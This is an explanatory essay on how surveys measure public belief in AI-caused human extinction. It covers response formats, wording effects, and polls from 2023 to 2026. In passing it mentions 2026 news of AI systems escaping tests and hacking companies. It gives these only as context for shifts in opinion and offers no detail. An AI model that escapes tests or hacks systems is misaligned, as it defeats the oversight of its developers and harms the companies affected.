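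Experts may also give a number to mean "I don't know," as some laypeople do with 50%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A layperson who repeats that 10% to a pollster would be passing on the expert's uncertainty rather than an estimate.

### Answers made up on the spot

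People with no opinion give a range of answers, not just 50. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who were asked the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that on a typical question only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these subjects and answered more or less at random to be helpful. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

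Other political scientists thought he was too hard on the public. Christopher Achen argued in the 1970s that vague questions caused much of the instability, since a person with a steady opinion may read an unclear question differently each time. Both problems can affect questions about AI extinction, because respondents may never have thought about the subject and can interpret phrases such as "severe disempowerment" in many ways.

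Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion on it, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. A high response rate to a question about extinction is therefore weak evidence that respondents had a view before hearing the question. Manski reported response rates of 95% and more for percentage questions, which shows that people will give a number, but most of his questions were about respondents' own lives.

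An opinion that someone forms during an interview can still have value. A person may think for a moment, draw on what they know about technology and governments, and arrive at an answer they would give again next month. But a single poll can't distinguish these answers from random ones.

### Answers that express a feeling

A respondent may understand a question but use the answer to express something else, which survey researchers call expressive responding. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, and asked which photograph had more people in it. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of his visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Hardly anyone could have misjudged the photographs by accident, so some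 Trump voters probably chose the wrong one to show support for him.

A person angry with AI companies could answer 90% to say that someone should stop them. Hostility could also push the answer down. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics of the industry who dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as an attempt to scare people. Someone who thinks companies talk about extinction to sell their products may answer 0% to avoid helping them. A pollster who knew only that the public distrusted AI companies therefore could not tell whether the average was too high or too low.

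Political scientists commonly detect expressive answers by paying people for correct ones. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know. A pollster can't do this with extinction, because nobody would survive to be paid for predicting it. Paying people to match an expert's figure would only show how well they could guess what experts say.

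### Follow-up questions and ranges

Pollsters can ask people what they mean by "50". The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who give this answer whether they think both outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure, and many say they are unsure. Bruine de Bruin and Carman put their follow-up to everyone, not just those who said 50. For questions about AI, this can also identify someone who says 10 because they heard it on the news. Neither follow-up would identify someone who answers 90 out of anger and insists that it is a good estimate.

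Respondents can also give a range, as Manski suggested. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, tested this in the Health and Retirement Study by asking people without dementia about their chance of developing it. They then asked whether each answer was exact, rounded or uncertain, and invited uncertain people to give a range. Nearly half had an imprecise probability in mind. People who settled on small probabilities after the follow-up had also tended to give higher ones at first. If the same happens with extinction, polls that stop at the first answer will make the public look more worried than it is. The format of the question can matter too, since people tend to give much lower answers when asked for a 1-in-X chance than when asked for a percentage.

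Letting people answer with ranges makes the headline figure less precise. If the 20% of the earlier sample who had no idea gave a range from 0 to 100%, and everyone else still averaged 5%, the mean could be anywhere from 0.80 × 5 = 4% to 0.20 × 100 + 4 = 24%. A pollster could report that interval, or the 5% average alongside the share of people who had no estimate, and either would be more informative than 14%.

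These tests give good reason to think that follow-up questions and ranges can identify people who are unsure of a number. But the tests concerned respondents' own survival and health, and people at least know their age, their habits and how long their parents lived. The share who say they have no idea could be much larger for questions about extinction.

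## The case for asking something other than a probability

People can have an opinion about a danger without having a percentage for it. A parent who keeps a child off a frozen pond thinks the ice might break but hasn't worked out how likely that is. On this view, pollsters should ask whether people consider AI a threat to humanity, how they rank it against other threats, and what they want governments to do about it.

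The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of existential risks, prefers this approach after trying percentages. Discussing its December 2025 survey, the survey's author said that many respondents "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they saw no existential risk from AI. The author also said that both methods had usually shown similar trends, so percentages may still be good enough for tracking changes over time.

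### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who includes AI counts as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The group surveys 300 adults in the United States who speak fluent English and use Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Existential Risk Observatory has published five results:

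| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% |

With random samples of 300, the rise from 24% to 34% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. But Prolific users are not a random sample of Americans, and the author warns that the 34% means little by itself because some participants don't take the question seriously. The author suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused the latest jump, but offers this only as a personal impression.

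An open list shows what comes to mind before a pollster has mentioned AI, but not how likely people think the events are. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% from nuclear war, 15% from climate change, 12% from a pandemic and 10% from AI, and leaves AI off her list. Ben gives AI a one-in-a-million chance but lists it first because he thinks everything else is even less likely. The Observatory would count Ben as aware of the risk and Ann as unaware.

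When readers raised this problem, the author replied that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. British evidence makes that doubtful. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put a similar question to 1,452 adults and weighted the answers to match the population. They estimated that 75% of British adults would name war or weapons of mass destruction, 65% climate change or other environmental damage, 37% pandemics, and 9% AI. About nine in ten respondents listed exactly three causes. Some probably added causes just to fill the spaces, but those causes still took spaces that AI might have had.

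This crowding can also create false differences between groups. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because they named climate change less often, which left room for another answer. Similarly, if Americans think less about pandemics than they did in 2022, the Observatory's figures could rise without any change in their opinion of AI.

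### Picking threats from a list

Pollsters can instead show everyone the same list of threats. In 2023 YouGov asked people in Britain to pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. The table shows YouGov's results, as Elsey and Moss report them, beside the results of Elsey and Moss's own survey.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a prompt, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
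| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people seem to have picked only two threats from YouGov's list, which would lower most of the percentages in the right-hand column, yet AI's share nearly doubled. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. Nuclear war's share also rose, but many people in the open survey may have written just "war", which Elsey and Moss put in a separate category.

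AI came fifth on YouGov's list, level with the loss of the world's bees. That ranking is useful to a government deciding which fears to address first, but it doesn't show how strongly people feel, because a person can be very concerned about AI and still leave it out of their top three. A separate YouGov poll asked Americans to rate their concern about each of nine threats, and 46% were concerned or very concerned about extinction from AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*.

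Rankings also force people to choose between dangers when they may worry about several at once. In experiments at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained aware of AI's present harms even after seeing apocalyptic warnings.

### Comparing AI with other risks

In a comparison question, people judge whether one risk is higher or lower than another. They may be able to do this even if their percentages are unreliable, just as someone can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what either weighs.

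*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support for this. The researchers asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI, ranging from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated both higher than the experts did, but both groups considered existential risks much less likely and much more damaging than economic or ethical harms. The two groups broadly agreed on the order of the risks while disagreeing about their size. The experts may not have been typical, since the researchers had invited 8,000 and only 120 took part.

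A pollster can also compare extinction with events whose chances are known. Someone might think extinction from AI this century is more likely than being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000) but less likely than tossing five heads in a row (1 in 32). The pollster then knows that this person's probability lies between 0.0003% and 3%, without having asked for a number. This works only if the person knows roughly how likely the benchmark events are. Someone who thinks lightning kills one person in a hundred will give an answer the pollster misreads. Coin tosses are safer because people can work out the odds.

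The outcomes have to match as well. A person who says a pandemic is a bigger risk than AI may be comparing another COVID-19 with human extinction. In an older US survey, researchers defined a "global risk" for all respondents as an event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population (GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces the definition). This sets the same threshold for every threat, but it also covers many disasters that would leave most people alive.

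### Agreeing that it should be a priority

Other pollsters ask what society should do instead of how likely catastrophe is. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 2,407 US adults that June and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When Rethink Priorities asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

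Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, although a majority of every age group agreed. A separate poll of US voters found 70% agreement with a very similar sentence. Voters may differ from other adults, but the polls also used different samples and slightly different wording, so the gap has no single clear cause.

People can disagree with the statement and still think extinction is possible. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems should come first. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them thought it posed other risks. Agreeing with the statement doesn't require a high estimate of the risk, either. In the June sample, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%.

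### How much risk is too much

An acceptable-risk question asks for the highest probability of disaster at which a person would still let AI development go ahead. A simple model shows what goes into the answer. Let B be how good the person thinks AI's benefits would be if all goes well, L how bad extinction would be, and p the chance of extinction. Going ahead is worthwhile when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, so the highest acceptable probability is:

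p* = B / (B + L)

Someone who thinks extinction would be 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good should accept a risk of up to 1%, or up to 10% if they think it would be nine times as bad. The acceptable risk falls as the outcome gets worse. *Big bang, low bar* makes this its main point and discusses how debates over AI neglect it.

Experts have no special authority over B and L, because these are value judgements. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to letting whichever scientists a research facility consults use their personal standards to decide how much risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) approaches the question theoretically, asking what chance of disaster a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A poll could put the same question to the people who would bear the risk.

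Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) measured a related threshold in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. In five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, they asked about extinction from any cause. The median American put its probability this century at 5%, but said it would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. This doesn't mean people would accept a risk below 30%, because a person might want much stricter laws at 5%, or refuse to allow a new technology that added even 1%, and still think other problems should come first. Participants did want society to spend far more on preventing extinction than it does now.

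Respondents' views on the relative importance of AI catastrophe were also hard to change with arguments. People may have more settled opinions about priorities than about probabilities, or they may have ignored the arguments because the subject seemed remote.

One drawback of asking people what risk they would accept is that they have to answer with another percentage. Someone who can't tell 1% from one in a million will struggle to choose between them as a limit. It helps to also ask the same person to estimate the risk. If they put it at 10% and would accept 2%, they think the risk is too high, and this is true even if both numbers are five times too large.

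### Deciding from the gist

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, gives a reason to expect that pollsters can learn little about people's decisions from percentages. According to the theory, people store information both verbatim ("a 5% chance of extinction") and as a gist, or basic meaning ("there is some chance of losing everything"). They usually decide using the simplest gist that separates their options, even if they remember the exact figures.

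Reyna and Brainerd tested this in 1991 with a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme is certain to save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. When the same programmes are described as a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people prefer to gamble, even though the two versions are mathematically identical. Reyna and Brainerd proposed that people reduce the first version to "save some" against "save some or save none", and the second to "some die" against "some die or none die".

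Their experiments supported this. When they replaced the numbers with vague words such as "some", people still switched between the certain option and the gamble. When they kept the numbers but removed the part about saving nobody, the switch largely disappeared, even though readers could have worked out the missing part.

Applied to extinction, the theory suggests that the difference between 0% and 1% could matter a great deal to people, because it separates "no chance" from "some chance", while the difference between 5% and 10% might hardly matter. But the theory doesn't predict which gist a person will take from a number. One reader may understand 5% as "we could all die" and another as "we'll almost certainly be fine". A pollster could ask people which of these is closer to their view. The main evidence for the theory comes from medical decisions, gambles and teenagers' risky behaviour,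 not from judgements about extinction.

### Whether the numbers predict support for action

If people decide from the gist, their stated probabilities should be only loosely related to the policies they want. The most direct evidence concerns extinction from any cause. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the 2018 survey of 395 Americans, people also rated from 0 to 10 how much the government should prioritise preventing human extinction. The correlation between this rating and their estimated probability of extinction was 0.19 for the next 50 years, and 0.18 for the next 100 and 500 years. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in people's estimates accounted for only 3–4% of the differences in their ratings.

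This correlation is weak, but the true one may be stronger, because random error in the answers pushes a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation between people in each answer were stable and the rest were noise (a reliability of 0.5), a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.18. The slider was also ambiguous, because one end was about government resources and the other was about priorities. Some people might want a strategy against extinction but not a large budget for it.

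The acceptable-risk model would also predict a weak correlation if people's limits vary widely. Someone who estimates a 2% risk and would accept 1% should want to stop AI development, while someone who estimates 20% and would accept 30% should let it continue. Both are using their numbers sensibly, even though the person with the lower estimate wants the stricter policy. Industry leaders may be like the second person. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all given estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews while running companies that build advanced AI. Commercial interests could also explain why they continue.

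To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask each person how likely they think catastrophe is, the highest risk they would accept, and whether they support a given policy. If people decide by comparing their estimate with their limit, the gap between the two should predict support much better than the estimate alone. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, support should differ most between people who say 0% and people who give any other number, and should change little as the numbers rise further.

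For AI, the available figures allow only a rough check. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. It later reported that 66% in the same poll thought AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction. Since 51% and 66% add up to 117%, at least 17% of adults, or a third of the pause's supporters, must have supported a pause while seeing extinction as not at all likely. The poll asked about extinction within 10 and 50 years, so some of them may have feared extinction after that. Others presumably wanted a pause for different reasons.

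Comparisons between groups are less informative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters saw AI's risks as more likely than experts did and also wanted slower development. But voters and experts differ in many other ways, including income and how much they stand to gain from AI, so the result doesn't show that the voters with the highest estimates were the ones who wanted to slow down.

### The problem of easy agreement

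Priority questions are very easy to say yes to, because few people want to oppose reducing the risk of extinction and agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A reader of *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* commented that people would probably also want the government to prioritise education or health care more, and that no government could prioritise everything.

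From the June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of US adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, while 59% agreed with the statement on extinction. At least 27% therefore did both. These answers are consistent, since people can want a government to prepare for a nuclear war that they rarely think about. But the overlap suggests that many of those who agreed would not put much effort into the cause.

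Policy questions are also sensitive to wording. YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause, while Rethink Priorities found 51% using wording it considered more neutral. One YouGov question included the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" and the information that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause. Pollsters can reduce easy agreement by making people choose between two opposing statements or divide a fixed budget among AI safety, health care and other causes.

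A budget would show how much people care, but not why. Many supporters of AI regulation may be thinking of something other than extinction. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* cared more about good governance than about any specific risk.

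Knowing which danger people have in mind matters when a policy addresses one danger but not another. A voter who wants a pause to protect jobs may lose interest if the government offers generous unemployment pay, while one who fears extinction will not. Rethink Priorities asked people who rejected the statement on extinction to explain why in their own words, and pollsters could ask the same of those who accept it.

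## How far the answer depends on the question

In polls taken within about a year of one another, the share of Americans who take the danger of AI to humanity seriously ranges from 27% to 73%. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters polled for the online magazine The Argument thought human extinction from AI was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

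Four other polls fall between these two. Yahoo and YouGov ran one in October 2025. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports another, about AI taking control of humans. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll by the research firm Public First. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

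| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025, US adults | How likely AI is to end humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March 2026, 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
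| Politico/Public First, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

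The polls differ in date, sample and the event they asked about, but much of the spread comes from how strong an answer a person had to give to be counted. Where people had to call extinction "likely" or a "high risk", or choose one of Politico's top two options, the figures are 27%, 33% and 37%. Where "somewhat likely", "moderate" or "somewhat concerned" was enough, they are 53%, 63% and 73%. This grouping is rough, and it is easy to find a pattern in six numbers after seeing them. But the ABC and Politico polls were only a month apart, and different cutoffs are a more plausible explanation for the gap between them than 30% of the country having stopped worrying in that time.

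The Politico poll alone could have produced several headlines. One in six Americans consider the destruction of humanity almost certain, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 63% see at least a moderate one. Politico chose the last figure for its summary, writing that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes that summary. The word "could" is fair to someone who sees a moderate risk, but "fear" in the headline goes further than the poll answers.

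The answer options also affect the result. Fox News let voters say they were extremely, very, not very or not at all concerned. A mildly concerned voter had to choose between "very" and "not very", and could be counted on either side of the 52–47 split. Quinnipiac offered "somewhat concerned", which accounted for almost half of its 73%.

Quinnipiac's question was also unusually easy to agree with. It asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person can be concerned about that while putting the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. Many of those concerned may not have been thinking of AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own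 to harm people, but more worried about people using the models to harm others.

"High risk" has a different problem, because in everyday English it can mean that an outcome is likely or that it is terrible. In the ABC poll, extinction came last of the five risks in the report, behind AI hacking secure computer systems (73% saw a high risk), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater inequality (54%). If respondents had rated only how terrible each outcome was, extinction would have come first, so they were paying some attention to likelihood. However, their answers don't show whether "high" meant 5% or 50%.

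### Concerned about what?

For years, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Rethink Priorities pointed out in April 2023 that people could read this question in at least three ways: how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. People who agree on the probability can therefore give different answers, as can people who feel equally anxious.

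In a YouGov poll from that same month, 1,000 respondents rated nine threats for both likelihood and concern, and the two ratings sometimes differed widely. For AI they nearly matched, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. For nuclear weapons the figures were 70% and 66%. But 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and only 42% were concerned about it. Some religious people may expect the world to end without worrying about it. The close match for AI may therefore be a coincidence, and one measure could change without an equal change in the other.

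Naming a cause seems to make people more concerned. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23% of the sample were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but hadn't said they were concerned about extinction in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. But these people had rated their concern, not the probability. A simpler reading is that they hadn't thought of nuclear weapons until YouGov named them, and the same may be true of AI.

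Concern in a poll also doesn't mean that people worry about the subject at other times, as Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry showed. In Jain's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

The YouGov poll of April 2023 asked how likely extinction from AI was but gave no date, so a person who expected it in the year 5000 could reasonably call it likely. Rethink Priorities, which asked about fixed periods, estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50. In the YouGov poll, 44% thought it at least "somewhat likely" at any time. The missing date probably accounts for part of the gap. "Somewhat" may also sound weaker than "moderately", and the two organisations used different samples.

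### The same question over time

A question with flawed wording can still measure change if the wording stays the same and people keep interpreting it the same way. Few questions about AI have been asked for long enough to do this. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is an exception. In early April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that the poll had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the technology leaders' letter calling for a pause. A few days later YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 people. It moved the question about the letter to later in the poll, dropped the one about intelligence, placed AI in the list of nine causes,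 and did not ask people who considered extinction from AI impossible how concerned they were. The result was again 46%. The earlier questions had apparently made little difference, unless the changes cancelled each other out.

The share then fell and later rose again. YouGov found 43% concerned in November 2023. MarketingProfs reported that a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults found 36% between late November and early December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be sampling noise. The 6-point rise in spring 2025 is less certain. YouGov put the margin of error of its June poll at about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only slightly smaller than the rise.

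Americans were more concerned about AI in April 2023, soon after the letter and amid heavy news coverage, than at the end of 2024, when AI systems were far more capable. Their concern therefore did not simply grow as AI improved. The apparent trend also depends on which polls are compared. Concern rose steadily across the 2024 and 2025 polls but was slightly lower in June 2025 than in April 2023.

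By September 2026, liberals were more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov kept asking about the same thing, so differences in the questions can't easily explain why only the liberal share changed much.

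Polls that autumn with other wordings also found more alarm on the left. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. ABC found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

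Yet the Fox News poll had found nearly the opposite six months earlier. Republicans (58%), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%) and very conservative voters (63%) were among the groups most concerned that AI would take control of humans. One possible reason is that the polls asked about different events, and conservatives may be more troubled by the loss of control than by extinction. Another is that some of Trump's supporters changed their answers between the polls to agree with him or to show support, since he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Repeating the Fox question would help to decide between these explanations. If Republicans were still among the most concerned, the difference in wording would be the better explanation.

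Repeated questions about AI in general give little support for attributing any rise in 2026 to the summer's news about AI systems escaping tests and hacking companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and the August poll had a similar number, so the 3-point difference could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People may have become more worried about extinction without changing their general opinion of AI, but these two questions can't show whether they did.

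### From "not at all likely" to 15%

Asking for an answer in numbers rather than words can change the apparent result more than two years of news can. Rethink Priorities surveyed US adults in April 2023 and again in June, recruiting both samples from the same website and weighting both to match the population. In April it gave respondents a choice of phrases for how likely extinction from AI was, and estimated that 66% of adults would choose "not at all likely". In June it asked for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%.

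These results are hard to reconcile. If 66% of adults think extinction is not at all likely, and half of adults put its chance at 15% or more, then at least 16% of adults must hold both views. Hardly anyone who thought they had a 15% chance of being in a car crash tomorrow would call a crash "not at all likely".

The surveys also asked about different periods, which makes the comparison less clean. The April question covered 10 or 50 years, while the June question covered about 77. Suppose a person thinks the chance of extinction is the same every year, and puts the chance by 2100 at 15%. Their chance for a shorter period of t years is:

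1 − 0.85^(t/77)

That comes to about 10% for 50 years and 2% for 10. A person might well call 2% "not at all likely", but 10% is harder to describe that way. The longer period could therefore explain much of the difference if the 66% refers to the next decade, but not much of it if the 66% refers to the next 50 years. In both cases, the difference would be easier to explain for people who expect the danger to grow late in the century.

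News probably doesn't explain the difference between the two surveys' estimates. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between the surveys, and the June survey showed it to respondents, which may have raised some estimates. But the share of people who worried about AI in their daily lives hardly changed. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen respondent from the earlier survey 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

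Some people may have been embarrassed to say in words that AI might kill everyone. Rethink Priorities looked for this in April by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people who hide an unusual belief may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. Embarrassment would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

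That leaves the response format. "Not at all likely" was the lowest choice on the verbal scale, and it probably attracted everyone who wanted to dismiss the idea, whether they thought the chance was zero or just too small to matter. On a percentage scale, those people have to choose a number, and only an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly 0. The most common answer was about 1%. Others may have chosen 5 or 10 because those numbers feel low out of 100, or 50 because they had no idea. Enough such answers would raise the median as well as the mean.

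The April survey is the better guide to how many Americans dismiss extinction from AI, because it let respondents say so directly. The June survey shows how widely the rest of the public's views are spread, which the April survey obscured. Rethink Priorities advised against summarizing the percentages in a single figure, and warned that people's answers could depend heavily on the wording and the options.

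### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A far larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format in which the public gave its numbers. For comparison with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates who were not taking part. They answered in percentages and looked fairly alarmed, but no more so than the experts. Their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

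The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it showed them ten events with known chances, including the following:

- a coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- being killed by lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

It asked them to fill in X so that extinction by 2100 had a "1-in-X" chance. The medians were now as follows.

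| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The last column comes from dividing 15 million by 20 and 30 million by 50. These drops are too large to be ordinary changes of mind. The estimates for a lesser catastrophe also fell sharply.

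Depending on the survey, a reporter could write that the public considers extinction five times as likely as superforecasters do, or 150,000 times less likely. The second comparison would be unfair, because the superforecasters had not answered in the 1-in-X format and might have given lower figures if they had. The size of the effect surprised the institute's researchers. One of them thought it would be smaller among the tournament's experts, many of whom already had an opinion, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

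The second survey did not necessarily find the public's real estimate. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and a species with that lifespan has about a 1-in-13,000 chance of dying out in any given 78 years. Humans are much more widespread than most mammals, but an estimate of 1 in 15 million would make them over a thousand times safer, and the mammal rate doesn't include the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. Few of the graduates can have had reasons to think humans are that safe.

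AI's share of the total risk hardly changed between formats. When the graduates answered in percentages, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes (2% out of 5%). In the 1-in-X format it was half. As a group, they seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how much of the danger came from AI, but not of how big the danger was. Individuals may have been much less consistent, since this compares only medians. The result still supports asking people to compare risks.

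The choice of average matters even more with "1 in X" answers than with percentages. If 90 people answer "1 in 15 million" and 10 answer "1 in 2", the median is 1 in 15 million, but the mean probability is just over 5%. A pollster who reported means could therefore miss most of a huge change in the typical answer. Averaging the values of X would be worse. If two people answer "1 in 2" and "1 in a million", the average X is 500,001, which suggests a tiny risk, but their average probability is about 25%.

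### Why the answers fell so far

Several explanations fit the result. The institute both replaced percentages with the 1-in-X format and added the examples. Respondents were also answering for the second time, which could have prompted some rethinking.

The examples may have worked as anchors. People had just read about very small chances involving lightning and future presidents, and 1 in 15 million is close to the 1-in-10-million example. But the list also included a coin toss, and answers were not pulled up to 1 in 2 on average. The anchoring explanation could still be right if people first decided that extinction was one of the rare events and then looked for a number in that part of the list.

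The percentage scale may also have been too coarse at the low end. People seldom use decimals, so they rarely give answers between 0 and 1%. If the graduates had always thought the chance was one in many millions, the 1-in-X format let them say so. This can't be the whole explanation, because a person who believes the chance is 1 in 15 million and has to answer in whole percentages should say 0, or perhaps 1. At least half of the graduates gave 5% or more for extinction from any cause.

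Or people may have had no probability in mind at all, only a feeling that extinction is very unlikely, which they expressed in whatever units the survey offered. People mostly see percentages used for ordinary uncertain events, such as rain or an election, where 2% or 5% sounds very low. They see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, where a chance sounds small only when X is in the millions. Someone comfortable saying "5%" might even find "1 in 20" alarmist, although they are the same number. This explanation fits fuzzy-trace theory, since the gist stays the same while the figure changes by a factor of 750,000. If the explanation is right, neither figure measures a belief about probability.

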